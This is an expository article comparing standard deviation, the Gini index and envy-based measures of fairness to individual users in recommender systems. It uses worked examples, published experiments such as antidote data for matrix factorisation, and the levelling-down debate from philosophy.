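# Standard deviation, Gini index and envy-based measures of fairness to individual users in recommender systems

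## How the three kinds of measure turn users' scores into a fairness score

Recommender systems pick the few items from a large catalogue of songs, films, products or job advertisements that are most likely to suit a particular person. They serve some people better than others. One listener may like most of the songs that a music service suggests, while another with more unusual taste likes hardly any. Researchers who study fairness to users commonly use three kinds of measure to quantify this unevenness. The standard deviation (SD) and the Gini index describe how far apart users' results are, and envy-based measures describe how much users would gain from one another's recommendations.

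All of them start from an effectiveness score, a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how good one user's recommendations are.

### From a list to a score

A recommender learns from users' past behaviour. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, separates explicit feedback, such as a star rating, from implicit feedback, such as a click or a purchase, which only suggests that the user liked the item. Recommenders then generally follow the process described in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026). A scoring function estimates how much a user would like each item. The system uses these estimates to rank the items the user has not yet interacted with, and the k highest-ranked items become the user's top-k list. Because screens are small, k is typically between 1 and 20.

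Most research on fairness in recommendation relies on offline evaluation, because testing lists on real people is slow and expensive. The researcher takes a recorded collection of interactions, hides part of it, trains the system on the rest and checks whether the resulting lists contain the hidden items. A hidden item that the user liked counts as relevant. Everything else counts as irrelevant, even though the user might love an item they have never come across. Rampisela points out that offline scores therefore tend to understate how good a system is. This also affects fairness, because a user with few recorded interactions has few hidden items for any system to find.

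Precision at k, the simplest effectiveness score, is the share of the k recommended items that are relevant to the user. A list of ten items with two relevant ones has a precision at 10 of 0.2, regardless of where those two appear.

NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, takes the order into account. In the version that *Correct and Weight* (2026) gives for items that are either relevant or not, a relevant item at rank r contributes 1/log₂(1 + r). The sum of these contributions is then divided by the largest sum that this user's list could have reached:

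NDCG@k = (sum of 1/log₂(1 + r) over the relevant items in the list) ÷ (sum of 1/log₂(1 + r) for r = 1 up to the smaller of k and n)

Here n is the number of relevant items that exist for the user. If a user has exactly two, NDCG at 10 is 1 when they are at ranks 1 and 2, and about 0.36 when they are at ranks 9 and 10. Precision at 10 is 0.2 in both cases, and it can never be higher for this user because there are only two relevant items to find. NDCG can still reach 1 because its denominator is the score of the best possible ranking for that user.

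Hit rate is coarser than either. *Informed Dataset Selection* (2025) defines a hit as 1 if a user's list contains at least one relevant item and 0 otherwise. The hit rate is the average over users, which equals the share of users with a hit. NDCG and hit rate both remain standard. *Eval4DiRec* (2026), a framework for comparing recommenders, uses both on lists of twenty items.

### What an average leaves out

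Papers normally report the mean of these scores over all users and rank systems by it. Two systems with a mean of 0.5 then rank equally, even if one gives every user 0.5 and the other gives half of them 1 and the rest 0.

*Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz, 2023) compares a new film recommender with the old one it might replace. Both were tested on 1,500 users with five hidden ratings each, and their lists were scored by rank-biased precision, which, like NDCG, gives more credit to relevant items near the top. The new system had the higher mean, 0.061 against 0.057, but a minority of well-served users pulled that average up. Its median user scored only 0.021, about a third of the mean, and the user at the tenth percentile scored zero to three decimal places. The median was still higher than the old system's 0.012, so the better mean did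 not come from a few users gaining at everyone else's expense. However, about 30% of users got worse recommendations from the new system.

A toy simulation in *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (2020) compares two ways of recommending five items to five users. The method that learned from logged clicks collected 2,916 clicks in total, 17% more than the other method's 2,484. Judged by total clicks, it was the better method, but two of the five users had much lower click rates under it.

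### When is a difference unfair?

A spread in scores is a fact about a system. Calling it unfair takes a principle, and the one that researchers in this area usually cite comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their subject was classification, with credit-card offers to website visitors as one of the examples, and their principle is that similar people should receive similar treatment. They turned it into an inequality:

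D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, M(x) is the set of probabilities with which the procedure gives x each possible outcome, and D measures the gap between two such sets. The distance d(x, y) measures how different the two people are for the task, from 0 for people whom the procedure must treat alike to 1 for people with nothing relevant in common. The difference in treatment may not exceed this distance. For example, if D is the statistical distance, one of the two options that the paper works out, and two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of seeing a particular card may differ by at most 0.1.

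The inequality is only as good as the distance d, which someone has to supply. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they concede that justifying access to such a distance is among the hardest parts of their framework. A procedure that treats everybody identically also always satisfies the inequality, however useless the treatment is. They therefore add a loss function, which expresses what the procedure is for, and look for the procedure with the smallest loss among those that satisfy the inequality. Two of the three families of measures have a similar weakness, as the first example below will show.

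Taken literally, with the whole list as the outcome, the condition fits recommendation badly. If two users reliably receive two different lists, the statistical distance between their outcomes is already 1, so almost any personalisation would require the users to be as far apart as people can be. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, apply the condition to effectiveness scores instead. With S(u) for the score of user u, and the plain difference as the gap, it reads:

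|S(u) − S(v)| ≤ d(u, v)

Two people may then get entirely different lists, as long as the lists suit them about equally well. This is a principle of individual fairness. Group fairness would require, for example, that older and younger users get equally good recommendations on average.

The three families discussed here all leave out d, so they use effectiveness but ignore how similar the users are. Rampisela and colleagues proposed a measure to fill this gap.

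### Three formulas

Let there be m users, and let μ be the mean of their scores. The standard deviation is

SD = √[ (1/m) Σᵤ (S(u) − μ)² ]

Ekstrand and colleagues mention the standard deviation (SD) as a simple gauge of how consistent a system is, and Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020) used it in *FairRec* to track disparity among the customers of online platforms. The SD is calculated from squared distances from the mean, so a user 0.4 away adds four times as much to the sum as a user 0.2 away. A user served unusually well raises the SD exactly as much as one served equally far below the mean.

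The Gini index comes from the study of income and wealth. Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018), in *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, carried it over to user satisfaction in this form:

Gini = Σᵤ Σᵥ |S(u) − S(v)| ÷ (2m Σᵤ S(u))

The numerator sums the absolute score differences over all ordered pairs of users. A survey, *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023), writes the denominator as 2m²μ, which is equivalent because the total of the scores is m times their mean, μ. The Gini index is therefore the mean absolute difference between users' scores divided by twice the mean score.

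That division distinguishes the Gini index from the SD. Suppose two users have scores of 1.0 and 0.5, and two others have 0.2 and 0.1. The Gini index is 1/6 for both pairs because one user scores twice as high as the other in each. The SD is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.05 for the second, because the absolute gap is a fifth as large. Which measure is better depends on whether one cares about ratios or absolute differences, and "fairness" could refer to either. The division also makes the Gini index undefined when every user scores 0.

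Both formulas need only the m scores. Which items stood in the lists, and who got which score, makes no difference to the result. Envy requires more, namely the score that a user would have had with somebody else's list. Write Lᵤ for the list of user u, and S(u, L) for the effectiveness of any list L when the items relevant to u decide what counts. The envy of u towards v, as Patro and colleagues define it, is

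envy(u, v) = max{ S(u, Lᵥ) − S(u, Lᵤ), 0 }

User u's envy of user v is the amount by which v's list would serve u better than u's own, or zero if it would not. Because envy is never negative, users who prefer their own lists do not offset other users' envy when a researcher averages. User u may also envy v without v envying u.

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, trace the idea of envy to work from the 1960s on dividing goods fairly. They note that it is more demanding in recommender systems, because a system can recommend the same item to any number of users, whereas a slice of cake goes to only one person. Copying v's list for u therefore takes nothing from v. In their view, a system is unfair when it fails to give a user a better recommendation that it already gives to others. They also see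 a philosophical advantage in envy, which compares two lists from the viewpoint of a single user. SD and the Gini index require the assumption that 0.5 for one person means the same as 0.5 for another, and comparing satisfaction between people is notoriously difficult.

With m users there are m(m − 1) of these pairwise values, and researchers have summarized them in three ways. Mean envy is the average over all pairs. Mean maximum envy averages each user's largest envy over all users. The share of envious users is the proportion of users whose largest envy exceeds a chosen tolerance, ε.

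For the SD, the Gini index and all three envy measures, researchers read a lower score as fairer, and zero is the best possible score, but the maximums differ. If users' scores lie between 0 and 1, the SD cannot exceed 0.5. The Gini index reaches 1 − 1/m when one of the m users has everything, which is 0.5 for two users and nearly 1 for a million. An SD of 0.25 therefore can't be compared directly with a Gini index of 0.17.

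### Two users, ten items each

Suppose that a system serves two people, Ana and Ben, with ten items each, and that the effectiveness score is precision at 10.

In the first example, the lists have no item in common. Two of the items in Ana's list are relevant to her and the other eight to Ben, while Ben's list has two items relevant to him and eight to her. Ana and Ben each score 0.2. Because their scores are equal, the SD and the Gini index are both 0, the best possible value, and Dwork's condition, applied to scores, holds whatever the distance between the two users. But each would score 0.8 with the other's list, so envy is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in each direction.

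If the system swaps the two lists, both users' scores rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and envy falls to zero. The SD and the Gini index stay at zero, because the two users' scores were already equal before the swap. This again shows that a system can do well on these two measures by serving all users equally badly.

In the second example, Ana receives ten relevant items and scores 1.0. Ben's ten-item list contains all five items that are relevant to him, so he scores 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and each score is 0.25 away from it, so the SD is 0.25. For the Gini index, the numerator is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6, which gives 1/6, or about 0.17. Envy is zero for both users, because Ana already has a perfect score and no list could contain more than five items relevant to Ben.

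| Case | Precision at 10 (Ana, Ben) | SD | Gini index | Envy in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| First example, lists exchanged | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second example | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |

The second system is arguably not unfair to Ben, since it already gives him the best result it can. The SD and the Gini index would fall to zero only if the system took five good items away from Ana, which would help nobody. Do and colleagues object to equal satisfaction as a goal for this reason. When users differ in the best result they can reach, equality requires giving the better-served users worse results. Rampisela and colleagues likewise hold that unequal effectiveness is not always unfair, since some users have a short history or narrow tastes.

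The gap may still be worth knowing about. The catalogue may have little to offer people like Ben, in which case the SD reveals a problem that a zero for envy hides. Or Ben may like plenty of other items in the catalogue, and the hidden part of the data happens to record only five of the items he likes. The formulas give the same scores in both cases.

The fairness score also depends heavily on the effectiveness score it is computed from. With NDCG instead of precision, Ben scores 1.0 as long as his five relevant items fill the first five places, because NDCG divides by the best score possible with only five relevant items. Ana also scores 1.0, so the SD and the Gini index both drop to zero, although neither list has changed. Patro and colleagues likewise divide each customer's score by the best score that customer could have had. Rampisela shows that, with recorded relevance, a score of this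 kind equals precision at k only if every user has at least k relevant items, and Ben has fewer.

With precision held fixed, the first system is fairer by SD and the Gini index, but the second is fairer by envy. The results differ because SD and the Gini index compare what two users got, while envy compares what one user got with what the same user could have had from a list the system gave to someone else.

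## Standard deviation: reducing the variance of rating errors with added data

Because the SD varies smoothly with users' scores, an engineer can adjust a system step by step to lower it. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella (2018) did this by inventing a few extra users, choosing film ratings for them and adding these ratings to the training data. They left the recommender's algorithm and its real users' data unchanged. The technique comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants fake ratings to distort a recommender's output. Rastegarpanah and colleagues call their benign version antidote data.

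### What the added ratings are meant to minimise

The recommender predicts star ratings by matrix factorisation. It represents each user and each film as a vector, a short list of numbers (eight in the fairness experiments). To predict a rating, it multiplies the matching entries of the user's and film's vectors and adds up the products. Training adjusts the vectors to minimise the squared errors on the known ratings plus a penalty for large entries.

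The score of user i is therefore an error, and lower is better:

ℓᵢ = average of (predicted rating − actual rating)² over the known ratings of user i

Individual unfairness is the variance of these errors, which is the square of their SD. With n users, the formula is

R = (1/n²) × sum of (ℓₖ − ℓₗ)² over all pairs of users k and l

The formula for R does not use the mean, but it gives the same result as averaging the squared distances from the mean. For two users with errors of 1.0 and 0.5, R is (1.0 − 0.5)² ÷ 4 = 0.0625, and the SD is 0.25.

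R depends only on the differences between users' errors. It is 0 for a perfect recommender and also for one whose predictions are all off by exactly one star. Rastegarpanah and colleagues point out that overall accuracy may therefore rise or fall as unfairness decreases.

The optimisation runs as follows:

1. Create the artificial users and give each of them a rating for every film, either at random or all the same.
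2. Train the recommender on the real and artificial ratings together.
3. Predict the real users' ratings, and calculate how R would change if each artificial rating rose slightly.
4. Move every artificial rating a step in the direction that lowers R, and cut off any value outside the permitted range of 0 to 5.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the ratings settle.

An artificial rating reaches the real users through the film's vector. If the fake users rate a film highly, its vector shifts, and so does every real user's predicted rating for that film. Step 3 multiplies three rates of change: how the film's vector responds to the artificial rating, how the predictions respond to the vector, and how R responds to the predictions. The last of these is

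4 × (predicted − actual rating) × (ℓᵢ − average ℓ) ÷ (n × number of known ratings of user i)

Suppose a user gave a film 4 stars and the system predicts 4.2. If this user's error is above average, both brackets are positive, and R falls when the prediction drops towards 4. If the user's error is below average, the second bracket is negative, and R falls when the prediction rises further above 4. The objective thus rewards worse predictions for users whom the system already predicts well. The artificial ratings cannot target only these users, because all users share the same film vectors. Step 2 also still fits the real ratings, which works against needless errors.

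Retraining in every round is slow, so Rastegarpanah and colleagues looked for shortcuts. They noticed that most optimised ratings ended up at 0 or 5 and most artificial users converged on nearly the same ratings. Their first shortcut therefore trains the system once with a single artificial user, gives each film a 0 or a 5 depending on the sign of the gradient, and copies that user as often as the budget allows. The second needs only the vectors the recommender has already learned.

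### What twenty invented users achieved

The experiment used MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million film ratings from about 6,000 people. Rastegarpanah and colleagues kept the 1,000 most active users and the 1,000 most frequently rated films, which left a table with about 36% of its cells filled. They hid 20% of each user's ratings for testing. The variance of users' errors on these hidden ratings was 0.1087 before they added any data.

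| Artificial users added | Full optimisation, random start | Full optimisation, uniform start | First shortcut | Second shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1084 | 0.1083 | 0.1084 | 0.1084 |
| 10 | 0.1054 | 0.0929 | 0.0816 | 0.0817 |
| 20 | 0.1157 | 0.0985 | 0.0800 | 0.0818 |
| 50 | 0.1086 | 0.0968 | 0.0830 | 0.0811 |

Adding twenty copies of one invented user cut the variance by 26%, equivalent to a 14% fall in SD, from 0.33 to 0.28. The full optimisation did worse than the shortcuts, and with twenty users and a random start it increased the variance. All four methods had lowered the variance considerably on the training ratings, so the full optimisation was probably overfitting to them.

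In the best case, overall error also fell. The spread narrowed mainly because predictions improved noticeably for the users with the largest errors, even though making good predictions worse could also have narrowed it. Rastegarpanah and colleagues report this result for one setting on one unusually dense dataset.

In *Explaining Recommendation Fairness from a User/Item Perspective*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2024) used the same variance to find out which users affect fairness. For one user at a time, they filled in the missing ratings with another model's predictions, retrained the recommender and looked for the smallest change to its weights that would reduce the variance most. They then added the filled-in ratings of the ten users who scored best on this test. On Amazon's Toys and Games data, the variance fell from 1.280 to 1.149 and the overall root mean square error from 0.959 to 0.939.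 On the smaller MovieLens 100K, the variance fell from 0.399 to 0.374, but the overall error rose from 0.942 to 0.946.

### How the SD responds to better and worse scores

These mixed results are possible because the SD does not measure the average. For example, four users might have effectiveness scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, where higher is better.

| Change | Scores | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
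| None | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Everyone gains 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Every score halves | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Best-served user drops to 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Best-served user rises to 1.0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

Adding a constant c to every score raises the mean by c, so each user's distance from the mean stays the same, and so does the SD. Multiplying every score by a positive number a multiplies the distances and the SD by a. If a system becomes half as good for every user, its SD therefore halves, and it counts as twice as fair by this measure.

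Variance gives outliers extra weight by squaring, and this effect is even stronger for rating errors because ℓ already contains a square. If a system misses all of one user's ratings by one star and all of another's by two, their errors are 1 and 4, and the variance then squares each error's distance from the mean. A few badly predicted users can dominate the variance, which helps explain why improving the predictions for such users was so effective in the antidote experiment.

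For scores between 0 and 1, the mean also sets a ceiling on the SD. The variance equals the average of the squared scores minus μ², where μ is the mean score. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the average of the squares is at most μ. The variance is then at most μ − μ², which gives

SD ≤ √(μ(1 − μ))

For a given mean, the SD is highest when every user scores either 0 or 1. This maximum is 0.5 at a mean of 0.5, 0.4 at 0.2, and only 0.14 at 0.02. A system that fails nearly everyone must therefore have a low SD, however unevenly it distributes its few successes. In one comparison of seven recommenders, the weakest therefore ranked as the fairest by SD. The maximum is just as low for a system that serves nearly everyone perfectly, so a low SD alone could indicate either kind of system.

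### Levelling down

The fourth row of the table shows the SD falling to zero because one user lost half their score and nobody gained. This is no quirk of the numbers chosen. If a user's score is g above the mean and drops by δ, the variance of m users changes by

(1/m) × [−2gδ + δ²(1 − 1/m)]

The result is negative for any drop up to 2g, so making a better-than-average user worse off lowers the SD unless the drop takes that user well below the old mean. By the same algebra, any improvement for such a user raises the SD, as in the last row.

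Do and colleagues' complaint about equal satisfaction applies here, and philosophers have debated its general form for decades. Parfit's *Equality and Priority* (1997) starts from the principle that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. On that principle, removing the inequality must be an improvement in one respect, however it happens. A natural disaster that brought the better-off down to everyone else's level would be good in one way, and so would blinding the sighted without helping the blind. Many people find this absurd, and Parfit called their objection the Levelling Down Objection. The philosopher Larry Temkin traces the name to Parfit's 1991 Lindley Lecture, though opponents of egalitarianism had long used the argument. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises many measures of group fairness on similar grounds, because a system can satisfy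 them by making every group worse off.

Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one of the things they value. Parfit illustrates this with three outcomes: everyone at 150, half the people at 199 and half at 200, or half at 101 and half at 200. Most egalitarians who also care about total well-being would rank the 199/200 outcome first, everyone at 150 second and the 101/200 outcome last. The SDs are 0, 0.5 and 49.5, so ranking by SD alone would put everyone at 150 first. The means are 150, 199.5 and 150.5, so ranking by the mean alone would put everyone at 150 last. Reaching the egalitarians' ranking requires weighing both.

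This reply does not fully answer the objection, which holds that levelling down is not good even in one respect. Temkin therefore argues against the assumption behind it, that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. The main counterexample is proportional justice, since it can seem better that people fare as they deserve even if nobody benefits. Temkin also draws on Ingmar Persson's argument that the assumption would count equally against prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. People who give up on equality because of levelling down often turn to prioritarianism.

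The objection does not apply to another kind of egalitarian Parfit describes, who believes that unequal outcomes are not bad in themselves but that it can be unjust to produce them. On this view, there is no injustice where nothing can be done. Ben had only five relevant items to find and received all of them, so he would have no complaint about scoring half as much as Ana.

The pluralist reply is the practical one for someone choosing a recommender. A lower SD is worth having if it comes from better results for badly served users, and they can check this using the mean or, preferably, the individual scores. An algorithm that minimises only the SD does not include this check.

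### From rating errors to ranked lists

A user who looks at ten recommended films never sees most of the predicted ratings, and accurate ratings do not guarantee a good list. Li and colleagues measured both rating errors and list quality on MovieLens 100K. Adding data from ten users chosen for their effect on fairness reduced the variance of rating errors to 0.374, with a mean NDCG of 2.84% for lists of five films. With ten users picked at random, the variance was 0.394 and the mean NDCG was 4.17%. The first system was fairer in terms of rating errors, but its lists were considerably worse on average.

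*TFROM* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) calculates the variance from recommendation lists. Its algorithm reorders recommendations so that sellers, such as the airlines on a travel site, get a fair share of customers' attention. This makes the recommendations somewhat worse for customers, and the algorithm is designed to spread that loss evenly among them. *TFROM* defines the result as fair to customers if they all have the same NDCG, and uses the variance of NDCG to measure how far the result is from that.

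Their NDCG differs from the usual offline version. It compares the system's own predicted ratings for the new list with those for the original list, so every customer scores exactly 1 before any reordering. The unaltered system therefore has a variance of 0, even if its lists suit some customers far better than others. The variance measures how unevenly reordering for fairness to sellers lowers customers' scores. The method openly aims to even out these losses, so customers who have lost less so far should lose more from then on.

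Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on flight bookings between Shanghai and Seoul, reviews of Californian businesses and Amazon clothing reviews. It usually reduced total recommendation quality by less than 10%. One of the methods they compared it with always recommends from the seller with the least exposure so far, regardless of customers' preferences. This method also had a low variance, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to its very low quality, which leaves little room for differences between customers. Their simulation of customers arriving one by one shows the same effect. Before anyone has received a recommendation, every customer's quality is zero, so the variance is zero too. The variance rises as the first customers get recommendations and falls once everyone has had some.

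A more recent approach to individual users does not use the variance. In *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System*, Baidya, Patra and Dash (2026) describe Li and colleagues' method as penalising deviations from the population mean, and object that it identifies affected users without helping them. Their own method looks for users with a low NDCG or few recorded interactions. For each such user, it temporarily adds items that a second model expects the user to like, retrains the recommender and checks whether the user's NDCG or the total NDCG over all users has risen. The added items stay in the data for the final training only if at least one of the two has risen.

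On MovieLens 100K, 27 of 943 users passed the check. Their mean NDCG at 10 rose from 0.163 to 0.216, and that of the other 916 users rose from 0.185 to 0.199. Without the check, the method added items for 372 users, and the averages fell both for them and for everyone else. Baidya and colleagues report mean NDCG and F1, a score that combines precision with the share of relevant items found, but no measure of spread. Their results therefore show that the selected users gained on average, but not whether differences between individuals shrank.

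They also ran the antidote method on the same data and obtained a mean NDCG at 10 of only 0.027, against 0.199 for their own method. Much of that gap probably comes from the underlying recommenders, because the one they built on already reached 0.184 without any fairness step. At these means, the antidote system's SD could not exceed 0.16, while the other's could be as high as 0.40. Comparing the two systems' fairness by SD would therefore favor the antidote system merely because its lists were so poor.

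On Amazon's beauty products, the selected users' mean NDCG at 10 nearly tripled, from 0.0084 to 0.0240, while the mean for all users rose from 0.0262 to 0.0645. The absolute gap between the two means grew from 0.0178 to 0.0405. However, the selected users' mean rose from 32% to 37% of the mean for all users, and this relative comparison is the one that matters for the Gini index.

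## Gini index: who pays when recommendations are made more diverse

A recommender that gives each user the films with the highest predicted ratings can show the same few films to almost everybody, while most of the catalogue never appears. Some researchers correct this with post-processing algorithms, which take the finished lists and swap some of the top films for neglected ones. Each swap removes a film that the system expected the user to like. Leonhardt and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how evenly these losses are spread across users.

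### Swapping favourites for neglected films

The experiments used MovieLens 100K and two common ways of predicting ratings: nearest neighbours, which relies on the most similar users or films, and non-negative matrix factorisation. Each user's starting list was the five films with the highest predicted ratings. Two algorithms then changed the lists. *Random* picks five films at random from a user's ℓ highest-ranked, with ℓ between 10 and 500. *Greedy* replaces top films with new ones whose predicted ratings exceed a threshold, until the number of different films recommended across all users has grown by θ, which ranged from 10 to 1,000.

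Leonhardt and colleagues measured in two ways how much of the original list a user keeps:

satisfaction = sum of predicted ratings of the five recommended films ÷ sum of predicted ratings of the user's top five

overlap = number of recommended films that belong to the user's top five ÷ 5

Score Disparity is the Gini index of satisfaction, and Recommendation Disparity is the Gini index of overlap. Applying Greedy to nearest-neighbour predictions raised the share of films recommended at least once from 1.6% to 60.5%. It also raised Score Disparity from 0.01% to 3.6% and Recommendation Disparity from 0.2% to 20.1%.

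The two disparities differ so much because replacing a film removes all of its contribution to overlap but reduces satisfaction only slightly. Suppose a user's top five films all have a predicted rating of 4.5, and the algorithm replaces two of them with films predicted at 4. The user keeps 96% of the satisfaction but only 60% of the overlap. If the only other user keeps their whole list, Score Disparity is 1.1% and Recommendation Disparity is 12.5%.

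A rough calculation suggests that a minority of users lost almost all the top picks that were replaced. MovieLens 100K has 1,682 films, so the diversity figures correspond to about 27 and 1,017 films. These differ by 990, exactly the difference between the lowest and highest settings of θ, which implies that the unmodified system recommended only about 17 different films across all 943 users. Their lists have 4,715 places in total. If each of the 1,000 new films took one place, the average user lost 21% of their top picks. Spread as evenly as possible, these losses would have produced a Recommendation Disparity of only 1.4%, because nearly everyone would have lost one film. If 200 users had lost all five favourites and the rest none, it would have been 21.2%. The reported 20.1% is close to this maximum, though the losses may have been less concentrated if Greedy made more swaps than it needed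 to.

Both measures assume that the recommender's predictions are correct. An unmodified list has a satisfaction and an overlap of 1 for every user, so both disparities are zero before any diversification, even if the predictions are completely wrong for some users. If a user's predicted favourites are all wrong, swapping one for a film they would love still lowers their measured satisfaction. The study therefore measures how unevenly an algorithm departs from the predictions, which may differ from how unevenly people enjoy their films. Patro and colleagues' *FairRec* also uses predicted scores as customers' utility.

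### The mean in the denominator

Because the Gini index divides the mean absolute difference by twice the mean score, μ, multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. If every score rises by a constant c, the differences stay the same but the mean increases, so the index falls:

new Gini = old Gini × μ ÷ (μ + c)

For the four users from the discussion of the SD, with scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the two measures respond as follows.

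| Change | Mean | SD | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Everyone gains 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Every score halves | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Best-served user drops to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-served user rises to 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Cowell's *Inequality* (2006) calls the first property scale independence. The variance instead satisfies translation independence, meaning that adding the same amount to every income leaves measured inequality unchanged. Economists usually assume scale independence, but this choice is disputable. According to Schwartz and Winship's *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, the economist Hugh Dalton believed that equal additions reduce inequality and proportional additions increase it. The Gini index reflects only the first of these effects, and the SD only the second.

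Because of the denominator, a system can become fairer by the Gini index even if the gaps between users don't narrow. This happened in *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics*, which calculates the index from users' click rates. People tend to rate things they already like, so a recommender trained on such ratings predicts poorly for everything else. The study compared four training methods on two datasets that also contain ratings of randomly chosen items, which it used as the test. In one dataset, 290 people each rated 16 random coats, and in the other, 5,400 Yahoo users each rated ten random songs.

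The basic method does not correct for the problem. Two others give more weight to ratings that users were unlikely to provide. The study's own method, CRRM, penalises a model if a slight change to its input changes its prediction a lot. The study reports the mean and the Gini index. Multiplying the index by twice the mean gives the mean absolute difference.

| Method | Coats: mean | Coats: Gini | Coats: mean difference | Songs: mean | Songs: Gini | Songs: mean difference |
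|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.486 | 0.351 | 0.341 | 0.274 | 0.549 | 0.301 |
| Weighted | 0.508 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.264 | 0.558 | 0.295 |
| Weighted and normalised | 0.501 | 0.341 | 0.342 | 0.264 | 0.559 | 0.295 |
| CRRM | 0.538 | 0.316 | 0.340 | 0.290 | 0.538 | 0.312 |

CRRM had the lowest Gini index on both datasets. On the coat dataset, the typical difference between two users was about 0.34 whichever method had trained the system, so almost all of the improvement came from the higher mean. On the song dataset, the typical difference grew. Someone who cares about ratios can still call this progress, since the same gap is smaller relative to a higher mean, but someone who cares about absolute gaps would see no gain in fairness.

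### When most lists miss

Offline tests often give many users a score of exactly zero. Let h be the share of users with a non-zero score, μ₊ the mean score among them and G₊ their Gini index. If one picks two users at random:

- both have non-zero scores with probability h², and they then differ by 2μ₊G₊ on average;
- exactly one has a non-zero score with probability 2h(1 − h), and they then differ by μ₊ on average;
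- otherwise both score zero and do not differ.

The mean absolute difference is therefore 2h²μ₊G₊ + 2h(1 − h)μ₊. The mean over all users is hμ₊, and dividing by twice that gives

G = (1 − h) + h·G₊

With precision or NDCG, a user scores zero exactly when the list contains no relevant item, so h is the hit rate. The Gini index is therefore at least the share of users without a hit. If 10% of users have a hit, the index is at least 0.9, even if those users all have the same score. Halving the Gini index among those users from 0.4 to 0.2 would lower the overall index only from 0.94 to 0.92. On sparse data, a high Gini index may mostly reflect a low hit rate. This might apply when comparing the seven recommenders in Rampisela and colleagues' study.

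Applying Recommendation Disparity to the Random algorithm is also a problem, because the index can be high even when every user has the same chance of keeping their top films. With ℓ = 500, about 95% of users keep none of their top five films, so the formula gives an expected Recommendation Disparity of about 0.95, compared with 0.18 at ℓ = 10. This disparity comes from the luck of a single draw and would even out if the system drew new lists often enough.

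In other cases, the Gini index's sensitivity to zeros is an advantage over the SD. If 2% of users score 1 and the rest score 0, the SD is 0.14, the same as when 98% score 1 and the rest score 0. The Gini index is 0.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

The Gini index is undefined when all users score zero, and Rampisela lists such division by zero among the neglected problems of fairness measures. If only one user in 1,000 gets a hit, the index is 0.999, close to its maximum. If that user's list also misses, a program that replaces the undefined value with 0 will report perfect fairness.

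### Ranks and gaps

Economists test inequality measures with the transfer principle, which requires measured inequality to fall when a richer person gives money to a poorer one, as long as the recipient does not end up richer than the donor. The Gini index and the variance both satisfy this principle. Retraining a recommender often raises one user's precision and lowers another's. The same algebra applies to these changes, even though no user gives precision to another.

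Number the m users from the worst served, with rank 1, to the best served, with rank m. The Gini index can then be written as a weighted sum:

G = Σᵢ (2i − m − 1) S(i) ÷ (m²μ)

Here S(i) is the score of the user at rank i. Moving a small amount ε from rank j to a lower rank i reduces the weighted sum by 2(j − i)ε, provided that nobody changes rank. The two measures therefore fall by

Gini index: 2(j − i)ε ÷ (m²μ)

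variance: 2ε(S(j) − S(i) − ε) ÷ m

When some of one user's score is transferred to a lower-scoring user, the change in the Gini index depends on how many places apart they rank, whereas the change in the variance depends on the gap between their scores. Take five users with scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.90. Moving 0.01 from the fourth to the first lowers the Gini index by 0.0085, three times as much as moving 0.01 from the fifth to the fourth. The second transfer lowers the variance almost 15 times as much as the first, because the gap between the two scores is 0.74 rather than 0.06. An engineer minimising the variance would start with the outlier, while one minimising the Gini index would give more weight to the order of the other four.

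Economists have disagreed about what the rank rule implies. Anthony Atkinson in 1970 and Paul Allison in 1978 concluded that, for typical income distributions, the Gini index responds most to transfers around the middle. Gastwirth, in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes*, objects that a transfer from the richest to the poorest person spans the most ranks and so has the largest effect. The two claims are compatible if Atkinson's is about transfers between people a fixed distance apart in income, since these span more ranks where the distribution is dense. Recommendation scores can be densest near the bottom. In Ekstrand and colleagues' film test, for example, the median was a third of the mean. The Gini index would then respond most to small differences among badly served users.

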